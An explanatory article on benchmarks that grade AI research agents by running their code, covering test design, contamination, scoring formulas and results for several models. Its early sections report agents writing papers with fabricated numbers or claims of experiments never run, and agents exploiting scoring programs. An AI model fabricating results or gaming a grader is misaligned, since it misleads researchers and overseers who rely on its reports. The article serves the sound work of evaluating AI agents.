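# Benchmarks that grade AI research agents by running their work

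## What it means to grade research by running it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, used to compare computer systems. Since 2023, machine learning researchers have built benchmarks for *research agents*. A research agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer text) together with software that lets it write code, run it and read the results. The agent is given a research task, such as speeding up a training program, repeating an experiment from a published paper, or working out an idea of its own and writing it up.

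In an *execution-grounded* benchmark, the score depends at least partly on what happens when someone runs the agent's work. A grader could instead just read what the agent submits, as a reviewer reads a manuscript.

### Agents, scaffolds and experiments

The software around the model is called the *scaffold*, or in some papers the harness. It supplies tools, a memory and a procedure. *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure as a loop. At each step, the scaffold sends the model a prompt with the task and the last few actions. The model replies with a short rationale and one action, such as reading a file, editing a script or executing it. The computer carries out the action in a working folder and returns the result, such as an error message or a column of accuracy figures. The scaffold adds the result to the memory, and the loop repeats until the model declares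 a final answer or time runs out.

A benchmark score measures a model and its scaffold together, and the choice of scaffold can matter as much as the choice of model. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) ran GPT-4o with three scaffolds on the same 75 data-science competitions. The model earned medals in 8.7% of them with the best scaffold, 4.4% with the second and 0.8% with the third. The best scaffold kept prompting the model to improve its solution for up to 24 hours, while the other two often let it stop early, sometimes within minutes.

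A machine-learning experiment has five parts: data, code, a training run, a metric and a conclusion. One MLAgentBench task uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Part of the collection is used for training, and the rest, the test set, is held out. The code defines a model and how to adjust it. During the training run, the computer repeatedly shows the model the training pictures and adjusts the model's internal numbers. The metric is the share of test pictures that the model classifies correctly. The conclusion might be that a change to the code raises this share. It holds only if the other four parts are sound. For example, a script that mistakenly measures accuracy on the training pictures will produce a high score that doesn't support the conclusion.

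### Why a finished paper is weak evidence

A paper shows the conclusion and a selection of the numbers, and a language model can write one fluently whether or not the training run took place. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) reports an early test of the AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes manuscripts. Five of its twelve experiments failed because of coding errors, and *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports that four of the seven manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers.

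That system ran on a model from May 2024. The problem has since shrunk, but only for the best agents. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine leading agents write 135 follow-up papers to existing scientific work. Of these, 114 failed an automated integrity check, most often because the paper claimed work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, but six of the nine agents never passed.

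*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested whether methodological flaws can be detected from a paper's text alone. A language model judged whether papers from two open-source research systems had flaws, such as choosing which experiments to report by their results on the test set. Its accuracy was 51%, about chance, when it saw only the paper, and 74% when it also saw the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites a later version of the study with accuracies of 53.7% and 81.5%.

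Running the code goes further than reading logs. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reran the solutions behind agents' papers and compared the scores with the printed ones. For the worst of five systems, the scores matched in only 42% of papers. The best system's scores matched in every paper, but it was the team's own, so that result deserves some caution. Outsiders often lack the material for such a check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 published research systems and found code for 83% of them, but the settings or execution records needed to repeat a run for only 38%.

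### What can count as evidence

Benchmark designers have several kinds of evidence to choose from, and each supports a different claim.

*Tests on code* run the agent's program on known inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones, which usually come from a *reference solution*, the original authors' code. These tests need few resources to run and give the same result every time. Ding and colleagues explain that they work well for ordinary software repair because a human wrote the test before the agent began, intending it to reject plausible but wrong fixes, and the test runs in a fixed environment. A pass shows that the code behaves correctly on the tested inputs, but not whether the method is any good.

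*A measured outcome* is a quantity that the grader reads from a run, such as how many minutes a training program takes to reach a set quality. Nobody has to interpret it, but the hardware has to stay the same from run to run, and the agent may find a way to satisfy the measurement without doing the task. Meng and colleagues found solutions that exploited the scoring program.

*Agreement with published numbers* is less solid evidence than it sounds. An accuracy of 0.91 is right or wrong only for a particular data split, data preparation and definition of accuracy, as Ding and colleagues point out, and papers often leave these unstated. A faulty implementation of the method can also come close to the published figure by luck. Still, agreement is considerably better evidence of a correct implementation than code that runs without error.

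*Gain over a baseline* compares the agent's method with a simpler one that the benchmark supplies. It suits open tasks because the agent is free to choose its own approach, but the size of the gain depends on how strong the baseline was. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) therefore also divides the agent's score by the score of the method in the original paper, so that 1.0 means the agent has matched the human researchers' result. A ratio above 1.0 would still not show why the agent's method worked, or whether its written explanation is true.

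An *LLM judge* is a language model that reads the paper, and often the code and logs, and scores the work against written criteria (the *rubric*). It can grade almost anything, including research with no known answer, but its verdicts depend on which model is the judge. The judge in *Into the Unknown* was GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the agents under test and scored best on integrity. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) had a model from another vendor grade 30 of the same submissions. The second judge ranked the vendors in the same order but passed twice as many papers. The ranking therefore seems to depend less on the choice of judge than the pass rate does, though 30 submissions is a small sample.

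The term "execution-grounded" covers all of this. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, a 2026 ICML paper, uses it for a system that tests a language model's ideas in real experiments and uses the results to search for better ones. Benchmarks can be execution-grounded to different degrees. In ResearchGym, the original paper's evaluation script computes the score. *MLR-Bench* (2025) instructs agents to base their results on real experiments and never to generate fake data, but an LLM judge gives the scores, so running the experiments affects the score only to the extent that the judge checks for it.

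### Two ways to obtain a result again

Many of these benchmarks involve *reproduction*, which means obtaining a published result again. An agent can do this by *re-running* the authors' code on their data, which can fail if a software library is missing. Another method is *re-implementation*, which means writing new code from the paper's description. This requires far more understanding from the agent and can fail if the paper left out an important detail.

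Researchers have no settled terms for the difference between repeating work with the original code and re-implementing it. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report from the NeurIPS conference, calls work reproducible when others repeat it with the same data and tools, and classes re-implementation as "robust". *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) classes it as "replicability". According to *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023), the Association for Computing Machinery uses "reproducibility" when a different team uses the same experimental setup and "replicability" when the setup is different. The Association once defined the two terms the other way round, as *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes. For the US National Academies, replicability involves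 new data, according to *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023). Readers who see "replication" in a benchmark paper therefore need to check whether the agent had the original code.

### From MLAgentBench to the benchmarks of 2025

Huang and colleagues presented MLAgentBench in 2023 as the first benchmark for agents that do machine-learning experiments. It has 13 tasks, most of them with a starter program, and an agent succeeds if it improves the metric by at least 10% over that starting point. The best agent, which used a Claude 3 model from early 2024, succeeded in 37.5% of attempts on average. It succeeded in every attempt at predicting house prices, an introductory exercise with a well-known dataset, but failed every attempt at some recent competitions.

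One possible reason for that spread is *contamination*, the presence of a task's solution in the data on which the model was trained. The recent competitions may also have been harder, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations. A year later, Chan and colleagues tested for contamination more directly with MLE-bench, an OpenAI benchmark of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. Many of the winning solutions are public. The team measured how familiar GPT-4o's underlying model was with each competition by averaging the probability it assigned to each successive word fragment of the competition page and its most popular discussions. GPT-4o did not do better on the more familiar competitions. The team also rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the competitions hard to recognise, and GPT-4o's medal rate was 8.4%,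 compared with 8.5% on the original descriptions. These results are decent evidence that contamination did little to raise GPT-4o's scores, but they are not evidence about later models.

MLE-bench scores an agent by the medal it would have won against the human entrants. Each attempt runs in a *container*, a sealed package of software that behaves the same on any machine. Without one, an agent might fail because a library is missing, and the failure would look like poor research. Most agents made three attempts at each competition because results vary from run to run. The paper calls these attempts "seeds". Strictly, a *random seed* is the number a program uses to generate its random choices, such as the starting values of a model or the order of the training data. Running the program again with the same seed, under otherwise identical conditions, produces the same choices.

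With several attempts per task there is more than one way to state a success rate. The usual one is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If an agent made *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them succeeded, the estimate for that task is

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that *k* attempts drawn at random from the *n* all fail, and averaging the result over tasks gives the score. An agent with two successes in eight attempts has a pass@1 of 25% but a pass@4 of 79%. In October 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model on MLE-bench at the time, had a pass@1 of 16.9% and a pass@8 of 34.1%. The larger number fairly describes what the agent can do if someone is there to pick out the good attempt.

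Those scores are out of date. *The FM Agent* (2025) reports that its developers' own system beat every other system on the leaderboard in 33 of the 75 competitions. We found no MLE-bench or MLAgentBench results for 2026 models.

MLAgentBench and MLE-bench have both been criticized for testing engineering more than research. According to *FML-bench* (2025), most MLAgentBench tasks fit into a single script, and MLE-bench puts much of its weight on managing data and formatting submissions. Chan and colleagues partly agree, conceding that Kaggle supplies a clear problem, clean data and a metric, while finding these is part of the work in real research. Two other 2024 benchmarks came closer to real research. RE-Bench gave agents and human experts hand-made research-engineering problems under equal time limits, and CORE-Bench tested whether agents could reproduce published results from the released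 code.

In 2025 designers turned to recent papers as a source of tasks. ResearchCodeBench, PaperBench, EXP-Bench and the Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark all start from work that humans have already done, which gives the grader something to compare with. MLR-Bench takes its topics from conference workshops and leaves the agent to find its own idea. Benchmarks that start from existing code often rely on *masking*, which means removing the parts of a code repository that the agent has to supply. For ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues removed each paper's new method and kept the data, the baselines and the evaluation script. They then put the method back and reproduced the published scores with small deviations. Without this check, an agent could fail because the task itself was broken.

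### Open tasks, weak checks, dear runs

More open tasks usually have weaker automatic checks and more expensive runs. If an agent only has to fill in one missing function, a test can check the result in moments. Into the Unknown is near the other extreme, because its problems have no known answer. The scientists who proposed the problems listed the conditions a good paper would have to meet, and an LLM judge decides whether each submission meets them. The 135 submissions took 1,943 hours to produce, an average of over 14 hours each. For six of the fifteen problems, the agent had eight H200 graphics processors, which are among the more expensive chips on the market.

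The rule has exceptions. According to estimates collected by Garikaparthi and colleagues, a task costs about $2 in MLR-Bench and about $466 in PaperBench, although MLR-Bench is more open. MLR-Bench is cheaper partly because its instructions keep experiments small, telling agents to use small models and only part of any large dataset. RE-Bench combines fairly open problems with a measured score, but it requires up to 640 gigabytes of graphics memory, 8 to 32 hours and about $123.

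ResearchGym sacrifices breadth to keep a firm check on results and run on a single graphics processor for $10 to $20 a task. It has only five tasks, drawn from 1,387 candidate papers that automatic filters narrowed to 90. Each agent attempts each task three times, so one lucky run among the fifteen raises its success rate by almost seven percentage points.

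## Testing research code against a reference implementation

Machine-learning papers often come with a public repository of the authors' code and settings. Benchmark designers can turn a paper and its repository into a test by removing the function that implements the paper's new method. The agent reads the paper and writes the missing function, and the grader compares it with the authors' version using a *unit test*, a check on one small piece of a program.

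The paper's original code is the ground truth, so an agent that faithfully follows the paper's description will fail if the two disagree.

### From paper to task

*SciReplicate-Bench* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applies this procedure to natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. Its 100 tasks are drawn from 36 NLP papers from 2024. In each task, the agent gets the passage that describes the algorithm, the name of the missing function and a description of its inputs and outputs. It can also consult the full paper, the works it cites and the rest of the repository.

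Making such a task takes about 12 hours of work per paper. Annotators first got the authors' code to run, and dropped the paper if they couldn't. They then moved the algorithm into a single function and removed anything that could make its output vary between runs, for example by fixing the random seeds. They drew ten test cases from the paper's own datasets and wrote a script to compare the outputs. The agent solves a task only if its function matches the reference in all ten cases. Because different computers can give slightly different numbers, users run the reference code and the agent's code on the same machine.

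Xiang and colleagues tested eight model configurations in 2025. Given only the passage and the description of the function, none solved more than 8 of the 100 tasks. The researchers then gave them a scaffold with tools for running code and for searching the paper, the repository and the web. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the models, went from 7 solved tasks to 39, and GPT-4o went from 4 to 27.

Most of this gain came from the tools for working with code. Claude solved 32 tasks with those tools alone, but only 5 with the paper-reading tools alone. A model that can't look up how a neighbouring function works has to guess, and a wrong guess stops the program. Without the code tools, about 80% of the functions contained what the team classed as syntax errors. With the full scaffold, the share fell to about 25%, and most of the remaining errors came from misusing other parts of the repository.

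The team also tried to measure whether the models understood the algorithms. They asked each model to comment its code to explain which step of the algorithm each part carried out. They then had GPT-4o match these comments with the steps in the reference solution, and computed a score between 0 and 1 from the matches. Without tools, the average score was 0.73, even though almost none of the functions worked. Xiang and colleagues conclude that models can understand an algorithm and still fail to implement it. This is plausible, but the score is weak evidence for it because the models had the paper's description in front of them and could earn much of the credit by paraphrasing it.

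### Code that runs but implements the wrong method

ResearchCodeBench turns recent machine-learning papers into executable programming tasks (*Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, 2026). *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark has 212 tasks, that the best model scored 37.3%, and that in 58.6% of errors the code ran but implemented the wrong algorithm or behaviour.

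An invented example shows how such an error can get past a test. Suppose a paper is about recognising animals in photographs, and most of the training pictures show cats. During training, a program computes a *loss*, a number that measures the model's error, and adjusts the model to make it smaller. The usual loss is the average error over all the pictures, so the few dogs hardly count. The paper proposes to average the errors within each class first, and then to average the results:

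$$L=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i\in c}\ell_i$$

Here *K* is the number of classes, $n_c$ is the number of pictures in class *c*, and $\ell_i$ is the error on picture *i*.

An agent misreads the paper and writes a function that uses the old method, averaging the errors over all the pictures. The test uses two cats with errors of 0.2 and 0.4, and two dogs with errors of 0.6 and 0.8. The correct function averages the cats to 0.3 and the dogs to 0.7, then averages those two numbers and returns 0.5. The agent's function averages all four errors together and also returns 0.5, so it passes the test.

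The agent's function would pass every other test with equal numbers of cats and dogs, so adding more of those tests wouldn't reveal the mistake. A batch with three cats (0.2, 0.3 and 0.4) and one dog (0.7) does reveal it, because the correct answer is still 0.5 but the agent's function returns 0.4. If the mistake went unnoticed, someone who used the function to compare the new loss with the old one would find no difference, and might conclude that the paper's idea doesn't work.

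*Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) examined model-written changes to open-source projects and found that failed fixes can go unnoticed in ordinary software too, because the projects' test suites lack the relevant cases.

*LMR-BENCH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides some data on how often tests and careful readers disagree about research code. It has 28 tasks from 23 NLP papers, with about three test cases per task. The team tried three OpenAI models in two ways. In one, the model received a single prompt with the text of the paper and the relevant code. In the other, it worked as an agent in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, and had to find the relevant code itself. People and an LLM judge then assessed the same functions that the tests had checked. The table gives the number of tasks out of 28.

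| Model and setting | Passed the tests | Fully correct according to people | Fully correct according to the LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, single prompt | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1, single prompt | 12 | 9 | 2 |
| o4-mini, single prompt | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| GPT-4o, agent | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1, agent | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| o4-mini, agent | 10 | 11 | 10 |

In the single-prompt setting, more functions passed the tests than people judged fully correct, which is what weak tests would produce. The gap disappears or reverses for two of the three agents. However, these are only totals, so GPT-4.1 as an agent has 9 by both measures, but these may not be the same nine tasks. The human verdicts are also imperfect. Yan and colleagues note that their annotators often judged the logic of unfamiliar code to be sound even when its output was wrong.

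The LLM judge was usually the strictest of the three. It compared each function with the reference solution, and in nearly all of its disagreements with people, it rejected code that they had accepted. Yan and colleagues think the judge gave too much weight to similarity with the reference. They recommend using a judge alongside tests, but based on these numbers, a judge of that generation would have rejected a lot of correct code.

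A better remedy is to run the tests on solutions already known to be right or wrong. *ProductWebBench* (2026), a benchmark for website code, has 479 correct reference solutions and 479 that are deliberately wrong but plausible. Before interpreting any model's failure, it confirmed that its checks passed all the correct solutions and rejected all the wrong ones. In the example above, a designer would submit the ordinary average as a wrong solution, see it pass, and add a batch with unequal classes. This approach catches only mistakes that designers anticipate, but they can easily anticipate that an agent that misunderstands a new method will often fall back on the old one.

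### Correct code that fails the test

Tests can also reject correct code. Xiang and colleagues point out that a programmer can compute a standard loss by calling a library function or by writing out the arithmetic, and the two versions may give slightly different outputs. A grader that requires an exact match would then reject one of them, even though both are correct.

One solution is to allow some tolerance. In LMR-Bench, annotators wrote a separate checking function for each task. Some of these functions measure the numerical difference from the reference, and others require a minimum similarity between two texts. The threshold is hard to choose. The wrong function in the cats-and-dogs example was off by 0.1, but its error would be much smaller on a batch with five cats and four dogs, so it would pass a test with a generous tolerance.

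Incomplete papers are a more serious problem. Xiang and colleagues compared the code for all 100 of their tasks with the papers' descriptions and recorded everything that was missing or contradictory. The missing details included batch sizes, thresholds, small constants that prevent division by zero, how to split the data, and early-stopping rules. The team then reran three models with this information. DeepSeek-V3 solved 47 tasks, up from 22. GPT-4o-mini rose from 17 to 22, and o3-mini on its lowest reasoning setting rose from 18 to 22. These last two gains are small enough that they could be due to chance.

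For DeepSeek-V3, at least, a large share of the failures had as much to do with details missing from the papers as with the model. It's fair to expect an agent to guard against division by zero without being told, as an experienced programmer would, or to find a setting that appears elsewhere in the repository. But if a threshold of 0.35 appeared only in the deleted function, an agent could pass a task that depends on it only by luck.

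Designers could supply all the missing details, as Xiang and colleagues did in this experiment. The benchmark would then measure programming skill more cleanly, but it would no longer test whether an agent can notice gaps in a description and fill them sensibly, which is a large part of re-implementing real papers. A reasonable compromise would be to report scores both with and without the missing information.

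### Masking more of the repository

The tasks so far mostly leave one gap in an otherwise complete program, while AutoExperiment varies how much code is missing. Kim, Wilf and colleagues described this benchmark in *From Reproduction to Replication* (2025) and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They replaced the contents of *n* functions with a command that stops the program with an error. If *n* were zero, the agent would only have to re-run the original code. As *n* grows, the agent has to write more of the program itself, and the task approaches full re-implementation.

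Masking functions, even many of them, is not the same as making the agent start with an empty folder, because the agent still has the authors' files and can see how they divided the work. With an empty folder, it would have to design that structure itself. EXP-Bench also masks code, but its tasks are whole experiments.

AutoExperiment checks the results of an experiment instead of the output of a single function. The agent receives a paper, its repository with some functions masked, and the command that starts the experiment. It has to fill in the missing functions, run the experiment and reproduce every original result to within a relative error of 5%. To prevent cheating, AutoExperiment removes all numerical results from the paper. It masks only functions whose absence causes an error, so that the agent can't succeed by ignoring them. On average, these functions have 26 lines and make about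 16 calls to other functions.

This check covers more of the program than a unit test does, but it can be less sensitive. Suppose the new loss in the example raises accuracy from 80% to 82%, a gain that could be the paper's whole contribution. An agent that implements the old loss by mistake gets 80%, which is within 5% of 82%, so it passes unless some other result reveals the mistake. A unit test with unequal classes would have caught the error. The best design would probably combine unit tests for the new method with a full run to confirm that the parts work together.

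Kim and colleagues found that success falls rapidly as *n* increases. Some of this fall is expected even if agents are just as accurate on each function in larger tasks. If an agent gets each function right 70% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will complete 70% of the tasks with one missing function but only 17% (0.7⁵) of those with five. To show that agents also become worse at each function as the task grows, one would have to compare the observed success rate with the rate this calculation predicts.

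Masking several functions at a time also produces many tasks. A paper with 23 suitable functions yields 23 tasks with one gap, 253 with two and 1,771 with three. The amount of evidence grows more slowly than the number of tasks, though, because they all draw on the same 23 functions in the same repository. An agent that can't write one of those functions will fail all 22 pairs that include it.

Kim and colleagues also found a significant gap between pass@1, the chance of succeeding in one attempt, and pass@5, the chance of succeeding in at least one of five. The agents could often produce a correct solution but not reliably, so a program that picked the best of five attempts would help a lot. The agent doesn't have the published numbers, which keeps the test fair but also makes such a program hard to build, because an attempt with a wrong method can run just as smoothly as a correct one.

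Agents that could run and debug their code sometimes did better than models in a fixed scaffold, which follows a set sequence of steps. This fits with SciReplicate-Bench, where the code tools accounted for most of the gain. In LMR-Bench, by contrast, all three models passed more tests with a single prompt than as agents, but the prompt already contained the relevant code from the repository, while the agents had to find it. Interaction helps when the model would otherwise lack information or be unable to correct its errors, and it helps less when the model has already been given the information it needs.

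### Recent papers against contamination

The solution to each of these tasks is, or once was, in a public repository, so a model may have seen it during training. This became a serious problem for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from open-source software. The best score on it had reached 97% by September 2026, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), but OpenAI had stopped reporting results on it that February because of contamination and faulty tests. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or the exact details of the problem for some of the tasks.

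Benchmarks usually try to avoid papers the model saw in training by choosing ones newer than its training data. Xiang and colleagues took only papers from 2024 for this reason. Yan and colleagues accepted papers from the previous five years, which gives much less protection. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) sorts its papers by release date and tests its system on the 40 newest, all released after 2025.

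This defence works only until models are trained on newer data. *Beyond Passing Tests* points out that the latest version of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, ends in April 2025, so models with later training data may have been trained on all of its problems. The papers in SciReplicate-Bench are older still. Its annotators rearranged the code, so a model couldn't repeat the original file word for word, but it could still draw on the original solution from its training data. To stay useful, a benchmark of this kind needs a steady supply of new papers, each of which takes 12 hours to prepare.

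An agent with web access could also find the original repository. This probably mattered little in SciReplicate-Bench, because the models without extended reasoning used web search only about 17 times on average over the entire benchmark, and the o3-mini configurations didn't use it at all.

We found no scores for 2026 models on SciReplicate-Bench or ResearchCodeBench, and know of none for AutoExperiment or LMR-Bench. The 2025 results are a poor guide to what current models can do. Kong and colleagues compare scores just below 40% on research code with scores above 76% on SWE-bench Verified and see a large gap between general programming and research programming. The gap may be real, but the scores come from different generations of models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the 39% on SciReplicate-Bench, while the higher figure describes the leading systems at the time of their survey. Checking whether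 the gap is real would require testing a newer model on new papers, because a high score on the old ones could come from memory.

### What a passing function is worth

Once written, unit tests take few resources to run and give repeatable results, but preparing the tasks takes a lot of work. SciReplicate-Bench required more than 400 hours of annotation, at 12 hours per paper. Yan and colleagues say their tasks need annotators with PhD-level expertise, which makes it hard to add more.

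The need for working tests also affects which papers a benchmark includes. Xiang and colleagues rejected repositories with poor structure, unclear documentation, missing data preparation or very high computing needs. Kim and colleagues looked for well-maintained code that corresponds closely to the paper. These criteria are sensible because a faulty repository would make the results meaningless. But they exclude many of the problems people encounter when they try to use published research, so an agent would probably do worse on a paper picked at random.

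These tests also cover only a small part of research. The designers have already chosen the function to implement and specified its inputs and expected outputs. In SciReplicate-Bench and LMR-Bench, the agent doesn't have to choose an experiment or interpret its outcome. A perfect copy of a useless method still gets full marks, and if the reference code contains a bug, an agent may have to reproduce it to pass.

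Some designers no longer require the agent's code to match the reference. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as a pass only if the submission beats the human reference on every metric and on every held-out workload, meaning inputs reserved for the final test. The agent can then use any approach that works, even an unusual one. But a pass no longer shows that the agent understood the paper's method, because it may have used a different one.

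## Measuring reproduction by training time: the NanoGPT speedrun

When an agent's task is to write a program that trains a model, the grader can measure how long the training takes instead of comparing the code with anyone else's. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) has 19 tasks built on this idea. In each, the agent receives a training program that once held a speed record and tries to match the program that later beat it.

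### The competition

The programs come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition run by the researcher Keller Jordan. Entrants train the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. This version has 124 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Entrants all use the same collection of web text, FineWeb, and the same kind of machine, with eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors. The clock stops when the model's loss on held-out text falls to 3.28.

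A language model's loss measures how well it predicts text. At each point in the held-out text, the model assigns a probability to the word fragment that comes next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, so better predictions give a lower loss. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 27 for a typical fragment. The organisers chose this target to match an earlier reproduction of GPT-2 by the programmer Andrej Karpathy, according to a copy of the competition's page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

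Under the November 2024 rules, which Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV* preserves, entrants must leave the data alone (except for how much of it the program processes at once), keep to the size limit and reach the target loss. They can change anything else.

The record fell from 45 minutes in June 2024 to under 3 minutes by May 2025. The history up to then has 21 entries, counting the starting program, and the improvements vary a lot in kind and size:

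| Record time before | Record time after | Gain | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.4 min | 24.9 min | 390 s | Muon, a new optimizer (the part of the program that decides how to adjust the parameters) |
| 8.2 min | 7.8 min | 24 s | A shorter number format for intermediate results |
| 7.2 min | 5.03 min | 130 s | FlexAttention, a software module for a central part of the model |
| 3.57 min | 3.4 min | 10 s | One setting lowered from 30 to 15 |
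| 2.992 min | 2.933 min | 3.5 s | A smaller batch size |

Some of these changes matter outside the competition. Other teams have since used Muon to train much larger models. Jordan concedes that some of the speedrun's methods probably won't work at larger scale, and that nobody can fully refute the objection that they only fit this one target. But he scaled the model in the October 2024 program up to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the GPT-2 of that size on a common language test for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version.

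### Turning records into tasks

The 21 entries give 20 steps from one record to the next. Zhao and colleagues left out one step because its gain came entirely from a newer version of PyTorch, the software library the scripts use. Each of the remaining 19 steps is a task in which the agent gets the earlier record's script and tries to reach the target loss as quickly as possible. The agent may not install software, change the data settings or alter the lines that print the log.

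The agent may also get a hint about what the human did next. There are three kinds:

- *Pseudocode* sketches each change in a few lines that look like a program but wouldn't run.
- A *text description* explains the changes and why they help.
- A *mini-paper* presents them like a research article, with an abstract, a method section and results.

DeepSeek-R1, a language model, drafted the hints from the two scripts and the competition's notes. People then checked and corrected the hints but missed at least one error. The text hint for the first task describes an increase in the learning rate from 0.0015 to 0.0018 as threefold, when it is only 20%. An agent that tripled the rate would set it far too high.

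An agent given a hint has to reproduce a known improvement from a description, while an agent without one has to find an improvement itself, from the same starting point as the human record-setters.

### The fraction of speedup recovered

The score for a task is the *fraction of speedup recovered* (FSR):

$$\text{FSR}_i=\frac{t_i-t'_{i+1}}{t_i-t_{i+1}}$$

Here $t_i$ is the training time of the record the agent starts from, $t_{i+1}$ that of the next human record, and $t'_{i+1}$ that of the agent's program. The fraction divides the time the agent saved by the time the human saved.

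Suppose the starting record is 300 seconds and a human cut it to 240. An agent that gets to 270 seconds has saved 30 of the 60 seconds and scores 0.5. An agent that returns the script unchanged scores 0, and one that slows the program to 330 seconds scores −0.5. An agent that beats the human with 220 seconds scores 1.33.

The benchmark score is the average FSR over all 19 tasks, so an agent earns the same credit for matching the first human improvement, which saved almost 14 minutes, as for matching the last, which saved 3.5 seconds. If the benchmark added up the seconds saved instead, the early tasks would determine most of the score.

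This makes scores on the late tasks very sensitive to timing errors, and the same program's running time varies from run to run. In the example above, a 2-second error changes the score by 2/60, or about 0.03. If the human had saved only 5 seconds, the same error would change the score by 2/5, or 0.4. On the benchmark's last task, it would change the score by more than half a point. The human gain is less than 16 seconds on each of the last six tasks, so the problem affects several tasks.

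Errors in the human times matter too, because they change the denominator. Zhao and colleagues therefore timed the human records again on their own machines. Averaging four runs also halves the random error.

The loss varies from run to run as well. A program that usually ends at 3.285 sometimes finishes below 3.28 by luck, so an entrant who tries enough random seeds can claim a time that the program doesn't reliably achieve. The November 2024 rules recommend aiming for 3.278 to leave a margin.

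### How the agents searched

The scaffold treats the task as a search through versions of the script. At each step, the model edits a script, the computer runs it for up to an hour, and the model summarises the output, including any error messages. The summary goes into later prompts. A full search could last up to 20 hours and took about 10 on average.

Zhao and colleagues compared five ways of choosing which version to edit next. In *flat* search, every attempt starts from the original script, and the fastest result wins. In *tree* search, the model repeatedly takes the fastest version so far and writes three variations of it. *Forest* search does the same but begins with three separate attempts. *AIDE*, a published scaffold, also begins with three attempts. About half the time it then tries to repair a version that crashed, and otherwise it writes one new variation of the fastest version.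 *Multi-AIDE* combines these repairs with three variations per step.

### Results from 2025

The team tested four models from early 2025: o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran every combination of task, hint, search method and model three times, for a total of 6,840 searches on machines with eight H100s each.

Without hints, every agent recovered less than 20% of the human speedup on average. Hints helped o3-mini most, and its average FSR depended heavily on which ones it got:

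| Hints given to o3-mini | Flat | Tree | Forest | AIDE | Multi-AIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Text | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Mini-paper | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Pseudocode and text | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| All three | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.46 |

The highest score, 46%, came from one search method with all three hints. With the same hints, flat search recovered only 24%. Pseudocode alone gave at least 40% with every method. Adding the other two hints raised the score by at most 3 points and usually lowered it. The 3-point gain could be chance, since scores varied by about as much between repeated runs.

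The low scores for mini-papers are discouraging for anyone who wants agents to reproduce real papers. A mini-paper is much shorter and more focused than a real one, and Zhao and colleagues had instructed DeepSeek-R1 to include the pseudocode in it. Yet o3-mini did much worse with the mini-paper than with the pseudocode alone. Zhao and colleagues suggest that o3-mini makes poor use of long prompts. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, scored between 0.06 and 0.20 with any single hint but up to 0.41 with all three.

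Repairing crashed scripts made little difference. Tree and forest search, which never return to a crashed version, did about as well as the two AIDE methods, which try to fix it. The task mattered more, and agents generally recovered less of the speedup in later records, when the easy gains had already been made.

The step from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes was especially hard. It depends on FlexAttention, which came out in August 2024, possibly too late for the models to have learned about it in training. Zhao and colleagues tested whether missing knowledge was the problem by giving the models material from a blog post, with an explanation of the module and examples of its use. With this material, o3-mini's FSR fell from 0.10 to 0.06, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 0.09 to 0.07. The drops are small, but explaining the module clearly wasn't enough to improve the results.

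In all of these tests, the agent started each task from a human record. In a separate experiment, o3-mini built on its own work instead, using multi-AIDE and all three hints. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, which would leave it at roughly 37 minutes by the published times, compared with 31.4 for the human record. Starting from its own script, it then recovered only about 20% of the next speedup, whereas it had recovered about 60% when starting from the human script. It recovered none of the third speedup.

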